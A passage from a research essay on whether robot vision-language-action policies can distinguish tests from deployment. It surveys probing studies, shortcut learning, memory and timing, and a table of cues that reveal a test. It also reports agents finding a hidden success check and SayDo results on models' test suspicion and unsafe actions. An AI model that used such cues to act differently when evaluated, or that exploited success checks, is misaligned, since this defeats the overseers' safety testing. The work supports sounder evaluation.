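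Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision maker absentminded if two moments on the same journey can belong to one information set. A memoryless VLA fits this definition whenever two moments of an episode look the same. Suppose the kitchen robot has to wipe the table twice. After the first wipe, the table may look just as it will after the second, so the policy must apply the same rule at both moments, even though it should wipe again at the first and stop at the second.

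They also describe what they regard as a paradox. A driver who has planned to continue at every exit reaches one and thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems worth 2 on average, more than the motel, so the driver wants to abandon the plan despite having learned nothing new. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that a careful analysis removes the inconsistency. The dispute matters less for a VLA with fixed weights, which carries out whatever rule its training produced and doesn't reconsider it on the way. It could matter for a planner that reasons in words about where it is.

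Two of Piccione and Rubinstein's remarks are more relevant to robots than to drivers. The first is that imperfect recall need not involve any loss of memory. Their driver might have a perfect picture of every junction and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth, just as a VLA might receive a minute of video and be unable to extract the answer from it. The second is their assumption that the decision maker is not allowed to use an external device to keep track of the past. A robot's surroundings often serve as such a device without anyone intending it. The plates already in the rack show how far the clearing has got, and the joint state shows where the last chunk left the arm. In principle, a memoryless policy could turn the mug's handle to the left while the clipboard was in view and respond to the handle afterwards, though imitation would not obviously teach it to do this.

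Imperfect recall applies directly to the theory of AI testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that can't tell testing from deployment as equivalent to one that can't recall having been tested.

### How large is the distance for real robots?

The theory doesn't say how far apart a real robot's tests and its deployment are. Researchers can't calculate the distance directly, because nobody can list every window that a kitchen might produce. They can train a classifier on recordings from both settings and measure its accuracy on new recordings. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that, with even odds,

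$$\mathrm{TV}(T, D) \ge 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. Chance-level accuracy is very weak evidence that the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed with the same recordings.

No such measurement seems to exist for a VLA's real trials and its use in households. A single figure would not settle the question, because a laboratory that rearranges the table at random before each trial would get a different result from one that puts the mug back on the same tape mark. To find out what history adds, researchers would have to repeat the measurement with windows of different lengths from the same recordings. If accuracy rose with length, the extra frames would be giving the classifier something it couldn't get from a single frame. If accuracy fell, the cause would be the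 classifier or its training, because a longer window contains at least as much information as a shorter one.

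## What a single camera frame already reveals

Researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to distinguish simulated from real observations using the activations of robot policies that learn from both. In the two main studies, the probes were usually right, even though the policies in at least one study probably had almost no observation history.

### Pushing a block in simulation and on a real table

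*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, by Adam Wei and colleagues, concerns a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. The arm is controlled by a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers step by step into an action chunk. The policy receives the position of the arm's tip and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. A person recorded the real demonstrations by controlling the arm, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The simulator resembled the laboratory but had different lighting, slightly different colours and simplified physics.

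Wei and colleagues trained more than 40 policies for the real arm and tested them in over 800 trials. Simulated demonstrations helped most when real ones were scarce. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and with the best mixture of real and simulated data it succeeded in 19.

They then fitted probes to the observation embedding and the final activation of four of these policies. The observation embedding is the list of numbers that the first part of the network produces from the input, and the final activation comes just before the output.

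| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Real share of training examples | Probe accuracy, observation embedding | Probe accuracy, final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

Under the accuracy bound in the previous section, 100% accuracy means that the distance between the two environments is close to its maximum, which is unsurprising given the lighting. The right-hand column is more interesting because it shows that later layers mostly kept the difference, although they could have discarded it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies learn that the environment matters for choosing an action.

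The policies' movements support the same conclusion. When one of them controlled the real arm, most of its action chunks were closest to chunks from the real demonstrations, although its training set contained ten times as many simulated ones. In simulation, most were closest to chunks from the simulated demonstrations. This comparison used one rollout in each environment, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

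The paper doesn't state how many observations the policy received at a time, but it was probably two. Wei and colleagues used a version of the original Diffusion Policy code and kept most of its settings. They report tuning only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of training steps. A configuration file for that code from Columbia University, for a tool-hanging task, specifies two observations, and so does one from Hugging Face for pushing a block using camera images. The differences in light and colour are visible in every frame, so the probes probably needed only one frame.

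These were small networks that learned a single task and took no language instructions. They are not VLAs, so the result may not apply to VLAs.

### Why imitation can reward telling environments apart

Suppose that, for the same view of the block, the real demonstrator moves the arm 3 centimetres and the simulated planner moves it 2. If half the training examples come from each source and the policy can't tell them apart, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 2.5 centimetres, which is wrong in both. (A diffusion policy would instead choose 2 on some occasions and 3 on others.) Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, derive the general rule. For an observation $o$, the best prediction is

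$$f^*(o) = P(\text{real} \mid o)\, f_{\text{real}}(o) + P(\text{sim} \mid o)\, f_{\text{sim}}(o),$$

where $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{sim}}$ are the best predictions for each environment alone, and $P(\text{real} \mid o)$ is the probability that a training example with this observation is a real one. A policy that imitates well therefore has to behave as if it had estimated which environment it is in. When the two environments call for the same action, the probabilities drop out of the formula and the estimate is worth nothing.

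Wei and colleagues tested both cases with a second simulator in place of the real world. It had warmer light, shadows and more realistic physics, and they could change each of these separately. When the physics differed, making the two simulators look identical slightly lowered success, and adding an explicit label for the environment restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical raised success, probably because the visual difference had only made it harder to transfer what was learned in one simulator to the other.

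The results fit the formula and are better evidence than the probes that these policies use the difference. They also indicate that the policies need it for little more than moving the block correctly under two kinds of physics, which is where the benefit came from.

### A newer test on harder tasks

Lei and colleagues repeated the comparison with three tasks: assembling a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. For each task they combined 50 demonstrations from the target environment, where the policy had to succeed, with about 3,000 from a simulator. The target was a real robot in one set of experiments and a second simulator in another. The second simulator could differ from the first in appearance, physics or both. The policies received an unstated number of recent images, stacked together.

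A small two-layer network, used as a probe, identified the environment with about 100% accuracy in every setting, including the one where the two simulators differed only in appearance and the physics did not require the policy to act differently. This result weakens Wei and colleagues' conclusion from the final activations, because information about the environment can evidently remain in a network even when it isn't needed.

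The physics-only setting is harder to explain. Lei and colleagues changed the objects' mass, friction and size but kept their appearance similar. On two of the three tasks, the policies did worse there than when both physics and appearance differed. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policies having trouble telling the two simulators apart. Yet the probe distinguished them easily, perhaps because a change in size is visible in an image. If Lei and colleagues are right, the activations contained the information but the policies made poor use of it.

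Two other methods train the network to represent the two environments similarly. One, based on optimal transport, penalizes the distance between the activations from each environment. The other trains a classifier to tell the environments apart while training the rest of the network to make that classifier fail. In simulation, both methods helped when between 1.6% and 30% of the training examples came from the target environment. Outside that range they often reduced success, most clearly on the two mug tasks.

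On the real robot, forced alignment made no clear difference. Ordinary mixed training succeeded in an average of 15.3 of 30 trials and each alignment method in 14.3, a gap that could easily be chance. Combining the adversarial classifier with an explicit label for the environment worked best, averaging 21 of 30. All these averages use the best of three mixing ratios for each task, which inflates the results for every method. In a separate simulated test, Lei and colleagues trained the network to keep the environments further apart, and average success fell from 52% to 47%. The most successful policies therefore shared most of what they learned across environments but still had information about which environment they were in.

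### When the scene overrides the instruction

VLAs show a cruder version of the same ability. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of datasets from many laboratories with over a million robot episodes in total. It compared only the first image of each episode, because later images usually look much the same. The images clustered by dataset, with little overlap. One frame is therefore often enough to identify the dataset, and with it the tasks the robot is likely to face.

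Policies trained on the collection act on this information. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one constituent dataset. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task found only in another constituent dataset.

To isolate camera viewpoint as the cue, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they fine-tuned π0, which receives no past images, on a real arm. One instruction always came with viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they swapped the pairs, π0 carried out the given instruction in only 20% of trials. Human raters scored it 0.6 for shortcut learning, the degree to which a policy performs the task that was paired with the viewpoint in training.

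Their mathematics explains why pooled datasets encourage this. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for what should not, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets that share no values of either,

$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $I(u,v)$ is the information that $u$ and $v$ carry about each other, $H$ measures how varied each of them is, and $C$ adds up the variety of both within each dataset, all in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the task completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and the ratio falls to a third.

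But $I(u,v)$ is one bit in both cases. Every viewpoint still belongs to only one dataset, so a single image identifies the dataset with certainty. More variety within each dataset makes knowing the dataset less useful for guessing the task, but removing the cue requires the datasets to share viewpoints.

Xing and colleagues also added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%. The two viewpoints were still as easy to tell apart as before, but π0 no longer used the viewpoint in place of the instruction.

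Newer models have the same weakness. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used scenes that training had paired with one target object and asked the models for a different, visible object. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. π0.5 also succeeded in 66.4% of trials on LIBERO's "Spatial" tasks with an unrelated random sentence as the instruction. On the "Goal" tasks, which all share one scene, a random sentence reduced its success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

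*LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA on images alone, without instructions. The model succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for a version that received instructions, so the instructions added little to what the policy could infer from the scene.

A VLA can overcome this habit. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to reverse a routine from its training data by putting dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tray, it did far better than π0.5 and π0.6. They attribute this to its improved ability to follow language. But the failures are more informative about a robot's knowledge of its own situation, because they show that one image can be enough for a VLA to behave as if it were back in a particular part of its training data.

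### Probes inside VLAs

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to keep features such as viewpoint, lighting and image noise out of the representation it uses to choose actions. They report that this representation then depended more on task content than on image appearance.

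Behaviour changed too. They trained a VLA on two groups of tasks, each filmed from a different side, and then tested it with the sides swapped. The ordinary version, which receives only the current observation and the instruction, never completed the task it was given and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Their version succeeded in 58% of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.05.

Developers can therefore train a policy to rely less on some single-frame cues, which they cannot do by shortening the observation window. Traces of the cues may still remain in the activations. In Lei and colleagues' policies, a probe separated the activations for the two environments even though they seemed to overlap.

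Researchers have mostly probed VLAs for the contents of the scene. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to all 33 layers of OpenVLA's language model. In most layers, the probes predicted facts such as whether a bowl was on a plate or in the gripper with over 90% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it looks because Lu and colleagues did not balance how often each fact was true and false. They dropped only facts that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, so for a fact that is true in 5% of frames, always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time.

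*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extended probing from the present state of objects to the effects of a candidate movement. Jiang and colleagues could read both the scene and the requested object from the activations of fine-tuned VLAs, even when the arm went for the wrong object. After fine-tuning, the activations grouped more by scene and less by object. A probe for whether a VLA represents its situation as a trial would be new.

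### Recognising a simulator is not recognising a test

A probe that separates simulated from real images may rely only on shadows. To show that a policy represents "simulation" in general, researchers would have to fit the probe on one simulator and find that it also works on another with different lighting. To show that the policy represents "test", they would need to find an internal state that appears in both simulated and real trials but is absent when the same robot does the same work for a customer. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues set out to find such a state.

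These results can be explained without assuming that the policy has a motive. Training rewards lower prediction error, and telling the environments apart reduced that error. The same explanation applies to π0's response to the camera viewpoint. π0 also picked up the wrong object during testing, which a policy trying to pass the test would be unlikely to do.

These results matter for safety testing when a developer tests a robot in simulation and then deploys it in real homes. In that case, a policy that can tell simulated frames from real ones can use that difference to tell testing from deployment. A single frame is enough for it to behave differently in the two, so shortening the observation window gives no protection.

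The evidence is much weaker for tests on a real robot. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the real demonstrations and real trials came from the same environment, and the network did not need to distinguish them. But Lei and colleagues' policies internally distinguished the two simulators that differed only in appearance, so a network might also represent the difference between a mock kitchen and a family's kitchen, provided the images differ.

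### What a prompt can give away

A robot model can also receive information about its situation as text, without needing a camera or memory. Kadam and Parsa's survey lists several models whose inputs identify the source of each training example. X-VLA, for instance, learns a separate set of input tokens for each dataset and robot. Wei and colleagues identify the environment with a single binary label.

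π0.7 receives labels that describe how an episode went. During training, its prompt can include the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of whether the robot is making a mistake in the current segment. People assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes. The labels allow the model to learn from poor demonstrations, and from rollouts that earlier models produced during evaluations, without copying their faults. Training omits all three labels from 15% of examples. When the model controls a robot, Ai and colleagues always set the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false", and they ask for a speed faster than most of the training episodes for that task.

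The labels affect how the robot moves, since a version of π0.7 trained without them did worse on every task in the comparison. They might also help it tell training from use, but this is inferred from the settings, and Ai and colleagues did not test it. A prompt with a quality score of 2 can only come from training. One with a score of 5 and no mistake could come from either, but is more common in use. If a quarter of training examples had that combination, it would be four times as common in use as in training, and the total variation distance between training prompts and prompts in use would be 0.75.

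Some mismatches would distinguish training from deployment more clearly. In training, the length and quality labels describe an episode that has already ended, whereas in deployment they only specify what is requested. A smashed mug on the floor would be unusual in a training episode with a perfect quality score, but it could easily happen to a deployed robot whose prompt always contains a 5. π0.7 can also receive images of the state it should bring about next. In training, some of these are real photographs from later in the same recording, which don't exist yet when a deployed robot is working.

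These fixed settings don't separate a test from deployment, because Ai and colleagues use the same ones in their evaluations. Training also gives the network no reason to learn what the settings imply, since every example it learns from is a training example. The risk would be greater if engineers used one prompt for trials and another for household robots, for example by labelling each site. A memoryless policy could then tell the two apart from the prompt alone, so using the same prompt in both would be safer.

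## How a robot could notice elapsed time, completed steps and resets

One camera frame can be enough to identify a simulator or a dataset, but it may not show whether the robot has just started a task or nearly finished it. Episode structure covers four facts: how much time has passed, which steps are complete, where the episode begins and ends, and whether the same episode has happened before. A robot can have one of these facts without the others. For example, the kitchen robot might detect that it has washed two plates but not whether that took one minute or ten.

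| Fact | What the robot needs from the past | When the scene can stand in for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed | A record reaching back to the event in question, plus a clock or a steady frame rate | Something changes at a known pace, such as water filling a sink |
| Steps completed | A view of each step, or a running count | Each step leaves a result, such as a plate in the rack |
| Beginning and end | Frames from both sides of the boundary, or a history that visibly starts somewhere | The starting arrangement looks like no later moment |
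| Repetition | Something stored from an earlier episode | The earlier episode left a mark, such as a wet rack |

### Steps that leave no trace

A robot can see some completed steps, such as plates placed in a rack, but a cup of tea may look the same before and after stirring. In *UniMem*, Osterberg, Wang and Schwager (2026) use the term "perceptual aliasing" for moments that look nearly identical but call for different actions. In their simplest task, a robot lifts a box and puts it down once, and an image taken halfway up could equally show the robot lowering the box. π0.5, which receives only the current frame, succeeded in 52% of simulated trials, while their version with a memory succeeded in all of them.

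Torne and colleagues got similar results on real robots. When π0.6 without memory had to find an object that a person had earlier put in one of four drawers, it opened the correct drawer 25% of the time. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder, it was right 50% of the time. Both figures match chance, so the scenes apparently gave π0.6 no usable clue, such as a drawer left slightly open.

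A policy without memory also can't tell that it has just failed. Torne and colleagues set a table at an unfamiliar height, so the gripper often missed a chopstick, and recorded people correcting the robot after each miss. They fine-tuned versions of π0.6 with and without memory on these corrections. The version with memory learned to change its grasp after a miss, while the version without memory tended to repeat the same failed grasp.

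Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ActMem*, sort memory tasks into three types and tested their own model on a real robot, with 40 trials per task:

| Type | What the robot must remember | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Something another agent did | Find the cup that hides a block | 75% |
| Exogenous | Something another agent did | Fetch scissors that are out of sight | 75% |
| Endogenous | Its own earlier actions | Search drawers without repeating any | 60% |
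| Traceless | Actions that barely change the view | Pull a set number of tissues from a box | 65% |

The types overlap, since pulling a tissue is also one of the robot's own actions. Dong and colleagues conclude that self-generated progress is the hardest to track, but the gap between 60% and 65% is only two trials. The division is still useful for thinking about resets, because a person laying the table again is an exogenous event that may leave no sign in the robot's own joint state.

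### What happens when someone edits the robot's past

A policy can succeed at a memory task without using its history. It might rely instead on something in the current view that happens to correlate with the right answer, such as the arm's resting angle. Yin and colleagues tested SimpleMemVLA for this by changing only the history.

The model's design makes such a test easier to interpret. Before each movement, the backbone writes a sentence naming the current subtask. The action head, which generates the movement, receives only that sentence, the backbone's internal activations for it, and the current joint state. Past events can therefore affect the arm only through these three inputs.

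In one task, the robot must pick up and place an object a set number of times. When Yin and colleagues masked the frames showing one completed repetition, the model's sentence changed from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made one extra pick. Masking a comparable stretch of frames with no repetition did not change the count.

In another task, the robot covers coloured blocks and later has to find the red one. Yin and colleagues replaced the footage of the covering with frames from a different rollout, in which the red block went under another cover, and the robot then chose that cover. Its choice did not change when the replacement frames showed the red block going under the same cover as in the original.

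These experiments show that the policy's choice depended on its observation history, whereas a success rate shows only that its choices tend to match the right answers. The current images, joint state, instruction and weights stayed fixed, so only the edited history could have changed the choice. The control edits make it unlikely that just any disturbance to the video would have had the same effect. The errors were also the ones expected from the edits, since removing one event lowered the count by exactly one. In SimpleMemVLA, researchers could both read the information and steer the arm with it, whereas with the progress probe in π0.5, described earlier, they could read the information but not steer the arm with it.

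Yin and colleagues also varied the length of the window. In the block-covering task, the decisive event came about 25 seconds before the decision, so the policy had enough history with a 30-second window but failed with a 15-second one. In a task that required counting button presses, success fell gradually as the window shrank, because each cut removed some of the presses. Shuffling the frames ruined performance on both tasks. Setting all the written timestamps to zero badly hurt counting but had no effect on finding the block.

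Useful evidence can be more than ten seconds old. On RoboMemArena, a longer benchmark of 26 simulated tasks, Dong and colleagues' model succeeded in 17.7% of trials without any history, 31.2% with the last ten seconds, and 52.3% with the full history, sampled over as much as 126 seconds.

SimpleMemVLA was trained directly to track progress. A separate vision-language model wrote subtask sentences for each demonstration, and the backbone learned to produce them. The experiments therefore show that a VLA can extract a fact from a minute of video when its training requires that fact, but not that it would pick up other facts in the same video, such as whether an engineer was present.

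A model can also keep the count in its internal activations, even when neither the current image nor its words contain it. Dong and colleagues examined ActMem, which has a similar design, on 100 demonstrations of pouring wine into a mug twice. They compared the moments after the first and second pours using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average features of the current image had a similarity of 0.99 between the two moments. For the activations that the model passes to its action head, the similarity was 0.22, and it rose only to 0.25 when the researchers forced the model to use the same sentence both times.

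### Counting frames is not measuring time

A list of completed steps doesn't show how long the current one has lasted. When Torne and colleagues removed the video history from their system but kept its written summary of past events, the robot could keep washing a plate or wiping a surface indefinitely. Both jobs change the scene gradually or not at all, and there was no new event to add to the summary until the robot finished.

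A robot that relies on frames alone can also misjudge how much time has passed. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, give the example of a robot making tea. Once the infuser is in the cup, the picture hardly changes, but the robot eventually has to lift the infuser out. In one of their simulated timing tasks, the robot had to press a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, and π0.5 without memory never succeeded. In another, the robot saw a brief cue and had to move through a passage six to nine seconds later.

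Liang and colleagues trained every policy on one observation every 0.1 seconds. A small policy with a recurrent memory, meaning a fixed-size state that the network updates at each observation, succeeded in 92% of trials on the passage task. When observations came half as often, its success rate fell to 4%. It had probably learned to count observations, and sixty of them now took twelve seconds instead of six. Supplying the actual interval between observations as an extra input raised success only to 5.3%. That interval had always been 0.1 seconds in training, so the network had no chance to learn what other values meant.

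Their own design builds the clock into the memory. Each number $h$ in the memory moves towards a target $\hat h$ by an amount that depends on the measured interval $\Delta$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = k\,h_{\text{old}} + (1-k)\,\hat h, \qquad k = e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

The network chooses the target and the time constant $\tau$, which sets how fast the number moves toward the target. Suppose a number is 1 when the gripper touches the button, its target is 0 and $\tau$ is 5 seconds. After three seconds it is about 0.55, whether the robot has received 30 frames or 15, provided the target and $\tau$ stay the same. With this memory, the success rate on the passage task was 97.3% at the original frame rate and 96.7% at half that rate.

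They then gave the trained policies false clock input. When they halved the reported intervals, π0.5 held the button for longer in all 50 paired trials, and when they doubled the intervals, it let go sooner in all 50. It did not succeed at the task under either change. A policy of this kind therefore depends on its clock input to track time, and an engineer who controls that input can make it act as if more or less time had passed.

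Language models are a looser comparison, because they can have access to the whole conversation and still handle time badly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1, since superseded, negotiated a job offer under a time limit of four to six minutes. They closed 12 of 300 deals when told the limit only at the start, and 97 of 300 when shown the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was a number of turns instead, they reached agreement at least 98% of the time.

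The models could have worked out the time, since the instructions stated that messages took time at a rate of 150 words a minute. Sehgal and colleagues note that the updates may have helped by drawing attention to the deadline, not just by supplying missing information. Either way, a complete history wasn't enough for the models to act on the time.

### Deadlines that an agent can't see

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error using rewards, and training often cuts each episode off after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analysed what happens when the agent's input contains no clock. States that differ only in the time remaining look identical to the agent, so the cut-off appears random. Its apparent probability in a given state depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, the chance of an episode ending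 in the starting position appears to be $1/T$ per step if the agent stays there for all $T$ steps, but zero if it always moves away at once.

In a simple example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping at the last step gives a total of 1, and jumping at the first gives −8. An agent without a clock can do no better than never jumping, while an agent with one can learn to wait nine steps and then jump.

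A clock can also change how much risk an agent takes. In another example, a car behind a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting in line has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash. An agent that received the remaining time adapted its choices to it, while one without a clock could only learn a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

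Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in 300 steps. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which would have made it fall over if the simulation had continued. When the limit never changes, an agent can learn such behaviour from elapsed time alone, which it could measure itself from the start of the episode. Clues in the scene that correlate with time, such as distance covered, can partly replace a clock.

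A time limit in training does not have to make a policy behave differently near the end of an episode. If the learning algorithm treats a timeout as a real ending, it sets its estimate of future reward to zero. For tasks that should go on indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues instead included the reward the agent could expect if the episode continued. A hopping robot trained this way on 200-step episodes kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

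*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning, now distinguishes termination, which depends on the state of the task, from truncation, which happens when time runs out. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, observe that most robot learning algorithms still treat time only as a fixed episode length or a scheduling constraint.

These results apply only indirectly to VLAs that learn purely by imitation, since training doesn't penalize such a policy for running out of time. They matter more when engineers then train a VLA with rewards. The policy could learn to act differently near the end of an episode if it had a clock, a memory reaching back to the start, or visible signs of how far the episode had progressed.

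### What outlasts an episode

A policy with in-episode memory may be able to detect that an episode has only just begun. SimpleMemVLA's video grows until it reaches 60 seconds, so a ten-second clip means the robot started ten seconds ago. After the first minute, the clip stays the same length and no longer provides this cue. Its timestamps count from the start of the window, so they are the same after two minutes as after twenty. Yin and colleagues also tried a variant whose timestamps count from the start of the episode. With those timestamps, the policy could in principle determine the elapsed time at any point.

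The end of an episode is harder to observe because no observation follows it. The kitchen robot might predict the end from an empty table, but a timeout in the middle of a task looks like any other moment until the program stops.

To reset a robot between trials, someone puts the objects back and the software clears the policy's memory. Osterberg and colleagues start every rollout with an empty list of events and a single image of the opening scene. Liang and colleagues set the policy's memory to zero at the start of each episode. If the software clears the memory after someone has put the objects back, the robot begins its fortieth trial with the same stored information as its first. If the recording instead continues while someone puts the objects back, the software treats the two trials as one long episode, and a quick reset could fit inside a one-minute observation window.

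A robot can use seconds or minutes of history to tell where it is within an episode. But to recognise a repeated trial, it needs either memory that carries over between episodes, which Torne and colleagues leave to future work, or a mark on the table from the last attempt.

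## What gives a robot test away

An evaluation cue is anything in a policy's input that appears more or less often in tests than in ordinary use. Its strength is the ratio of the two frequencies. In the earlier example, the tape marks appear 70% of the time in tests and 20% of the time in ordinary use, so they favour a test by 3.5 to 1. The same object can be a cue for one robot and not for another. For example, engineers often fix a printed pattern near a robot to calibrate its cameras, but the pattern is evidence of a laboratory only if household robots don't have one too.

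Some cues are visible at a glance, while others require several episodes:

| Cue | Why tests contain it | History needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images, a calibration pattern, a familiar laboratory bench | Simulators and fixed test stations | One frame |
| An object that suddenly rights itself | Test software corrects a failed placement | Frames from before and after |
| A world that stands still while the model computes | The simulator pauses | Two frames and a clock |
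| An operator whose replies ignore what the robot said | Every run uses the same script | A few exchanges |
| An experimenter who steps in | Someone has to rescue or stop the robot | Seconds to minutes |
| The same starting layout again | Engineers repeat trials | Several episodes |

Most of this table is inference from how engineers run tests. Probes trained on policies' activations have distinguished rendered images from real ones, but nobody seems to have checked whether a VLA represents the other cues as signs of a test.

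### Simulated tests

Developers commonly combine real and simulated tests. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), for example, reports results for one robot model on real robots and on three simulated benchmarks. Simulators are cheap and repeatable, but their images can differ visibly from camera images. Reducing that difference also makes the test more useful. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from Grid Robotics, cites the SIMPLER benchmark, in which simulated success closely tracked real success once researchers reduced the differences in control and appearance.

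Many simulators also pause the world while the model computes. Suppose a ball rolls across the table at 25 centimetres a second and the model takes 0.6 seconds to compute a movement. In a real kitchen the ball travels 15 centimetres in that time, but in a paused simulator it doesn't move. A memoryless policy receives one image of the ball in either case, whereas a policy with earlier frames and a real clock could detect that the ball had moved too little for the time elapsed.

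The pause also makes tests easier. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites RT-Safe, a benchmark on which eight vision-language models completed hard routes safely in 19.8% of paused runs and 0.7% of runs in which the world kept moving. On another simulated benchmark, RoboQuest, episodes with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 10.4 minutes of simulated time and 53.8 minutes of real time. A single reading of both times would give a policy strong evidence that it was in a simulation.

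A learned video simulator replaces the physics program with a network that generates the next camera images from the robot's actions. Single frames from a good simulator may look like photographs, so signs of simulation are more likely to appear across several frames. For example, a mug might leave the picture and come back with a different handle. A memoryless policy couldn't detect that change.

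Information from outside the camera feed can also give a test away. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a roadmap paper, describes a study in which AI agents read files about the objects in a simulated scene, which a physical robot couldn't have done, and found a hidden success check within one session. The paper therefore recommends that researchers disclose everything a model receives, including its camera history and any signal of success.

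### Tests on real robots

Comparing two policies fairly requires testing both under the same conditions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends giving competing policies the same scenes and reporting how much human help and how many resets each one needed. If five policies each get one trial from the same 20 arrangements, an engineer watching all the trials sees each arrangement five times, but each policy sees it only once. A policy can use repetition as a cue only if it gets several trials from the same arrangement and remembers the earlier ones.

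On shared real-robot benchmarks, several laboratories test policies on the same kind of arm, often with similar camera positions. This makes results comparable but could also make the test station recognisable. The first image of an episode is often enough to identify its public dataset, as the clusters in Open X-Embodiment showed. If a policy's training data includes images from a test station, one frame might also be enough for the policy to identify that station. The policy would still have to associate the station with testing, because the same bench may also have been used to record demonstrations.

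People's behavior can also give a test away. An experimenter may catch a falling glass or press the stop button, and a robot with a few seconds of history could detect the interruption. A single rescue is weak evidence of a test, since a parent in a kitchen would catch the glass too. Rescues that always come from a person standing in the same place, with one hand near the stop button, would be stronger evidence.

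### SayDo, the closest direct evidence

The most direct evidence on whether robot controllers recognise tests comes from Alt's SayDo, the benchmark of general vision-language models described at the start. Each of its eleven tasks has a hazardous version and a harmless control, and ten also have a version with a safe way to finish the task. Six models attempted each version ten times in each of six settings. Alt excluded 40 episodes in which the hazard never arose, which left 11,480.

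In the first two settings, the model answers a written question, first about an imaginary robot and then as the robot itself. In the third, it gets an image instead of a description. In the fourth, it writes a complete plan as a list of robot commands. In the last two, it issues one command at a time and receives the result, either as a written sensor log or as camera images from a simulated arm.

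Models took the dangerous action in 14% of hazardous episodes in the first setting and 47% in the last. Only the three open-weight models showed a measurable increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Models flagged the danger before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes.

Suspicion of a test, as labelled by Alt's classifier, mostly went the other way:

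| Setting | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, suspicious | Kimi K3, suspicious | Qwen3.8-27B, suspicious | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an imaginary robot | 61% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| Question to the model as the robot | 43% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Image | 33% | 17% | 36% | 21% |
| Written plan | 57% | 10% | 0% | 49% |
| Step by step, sensor log | 9% | 5% | 0% | 48% |
| Step by step, simulated arm | 29% | 9% | 2% | 80% |

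Across all models with visible reasoning, the average rate was 19% for single answers and 6% for step-by-step control, as mentioned earlier. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the images were not photorealistic. The classifier is unlikely to have caused the pattern, because a revised prompt and a second classifier agreed with the original on 97–98% of episodes. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the lower rate in step-by-step control either, at least for DeepSeek's model, which wrote more in the simulator than in any single-answer setting.

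### Why SayDo doesn't measure the effect of history

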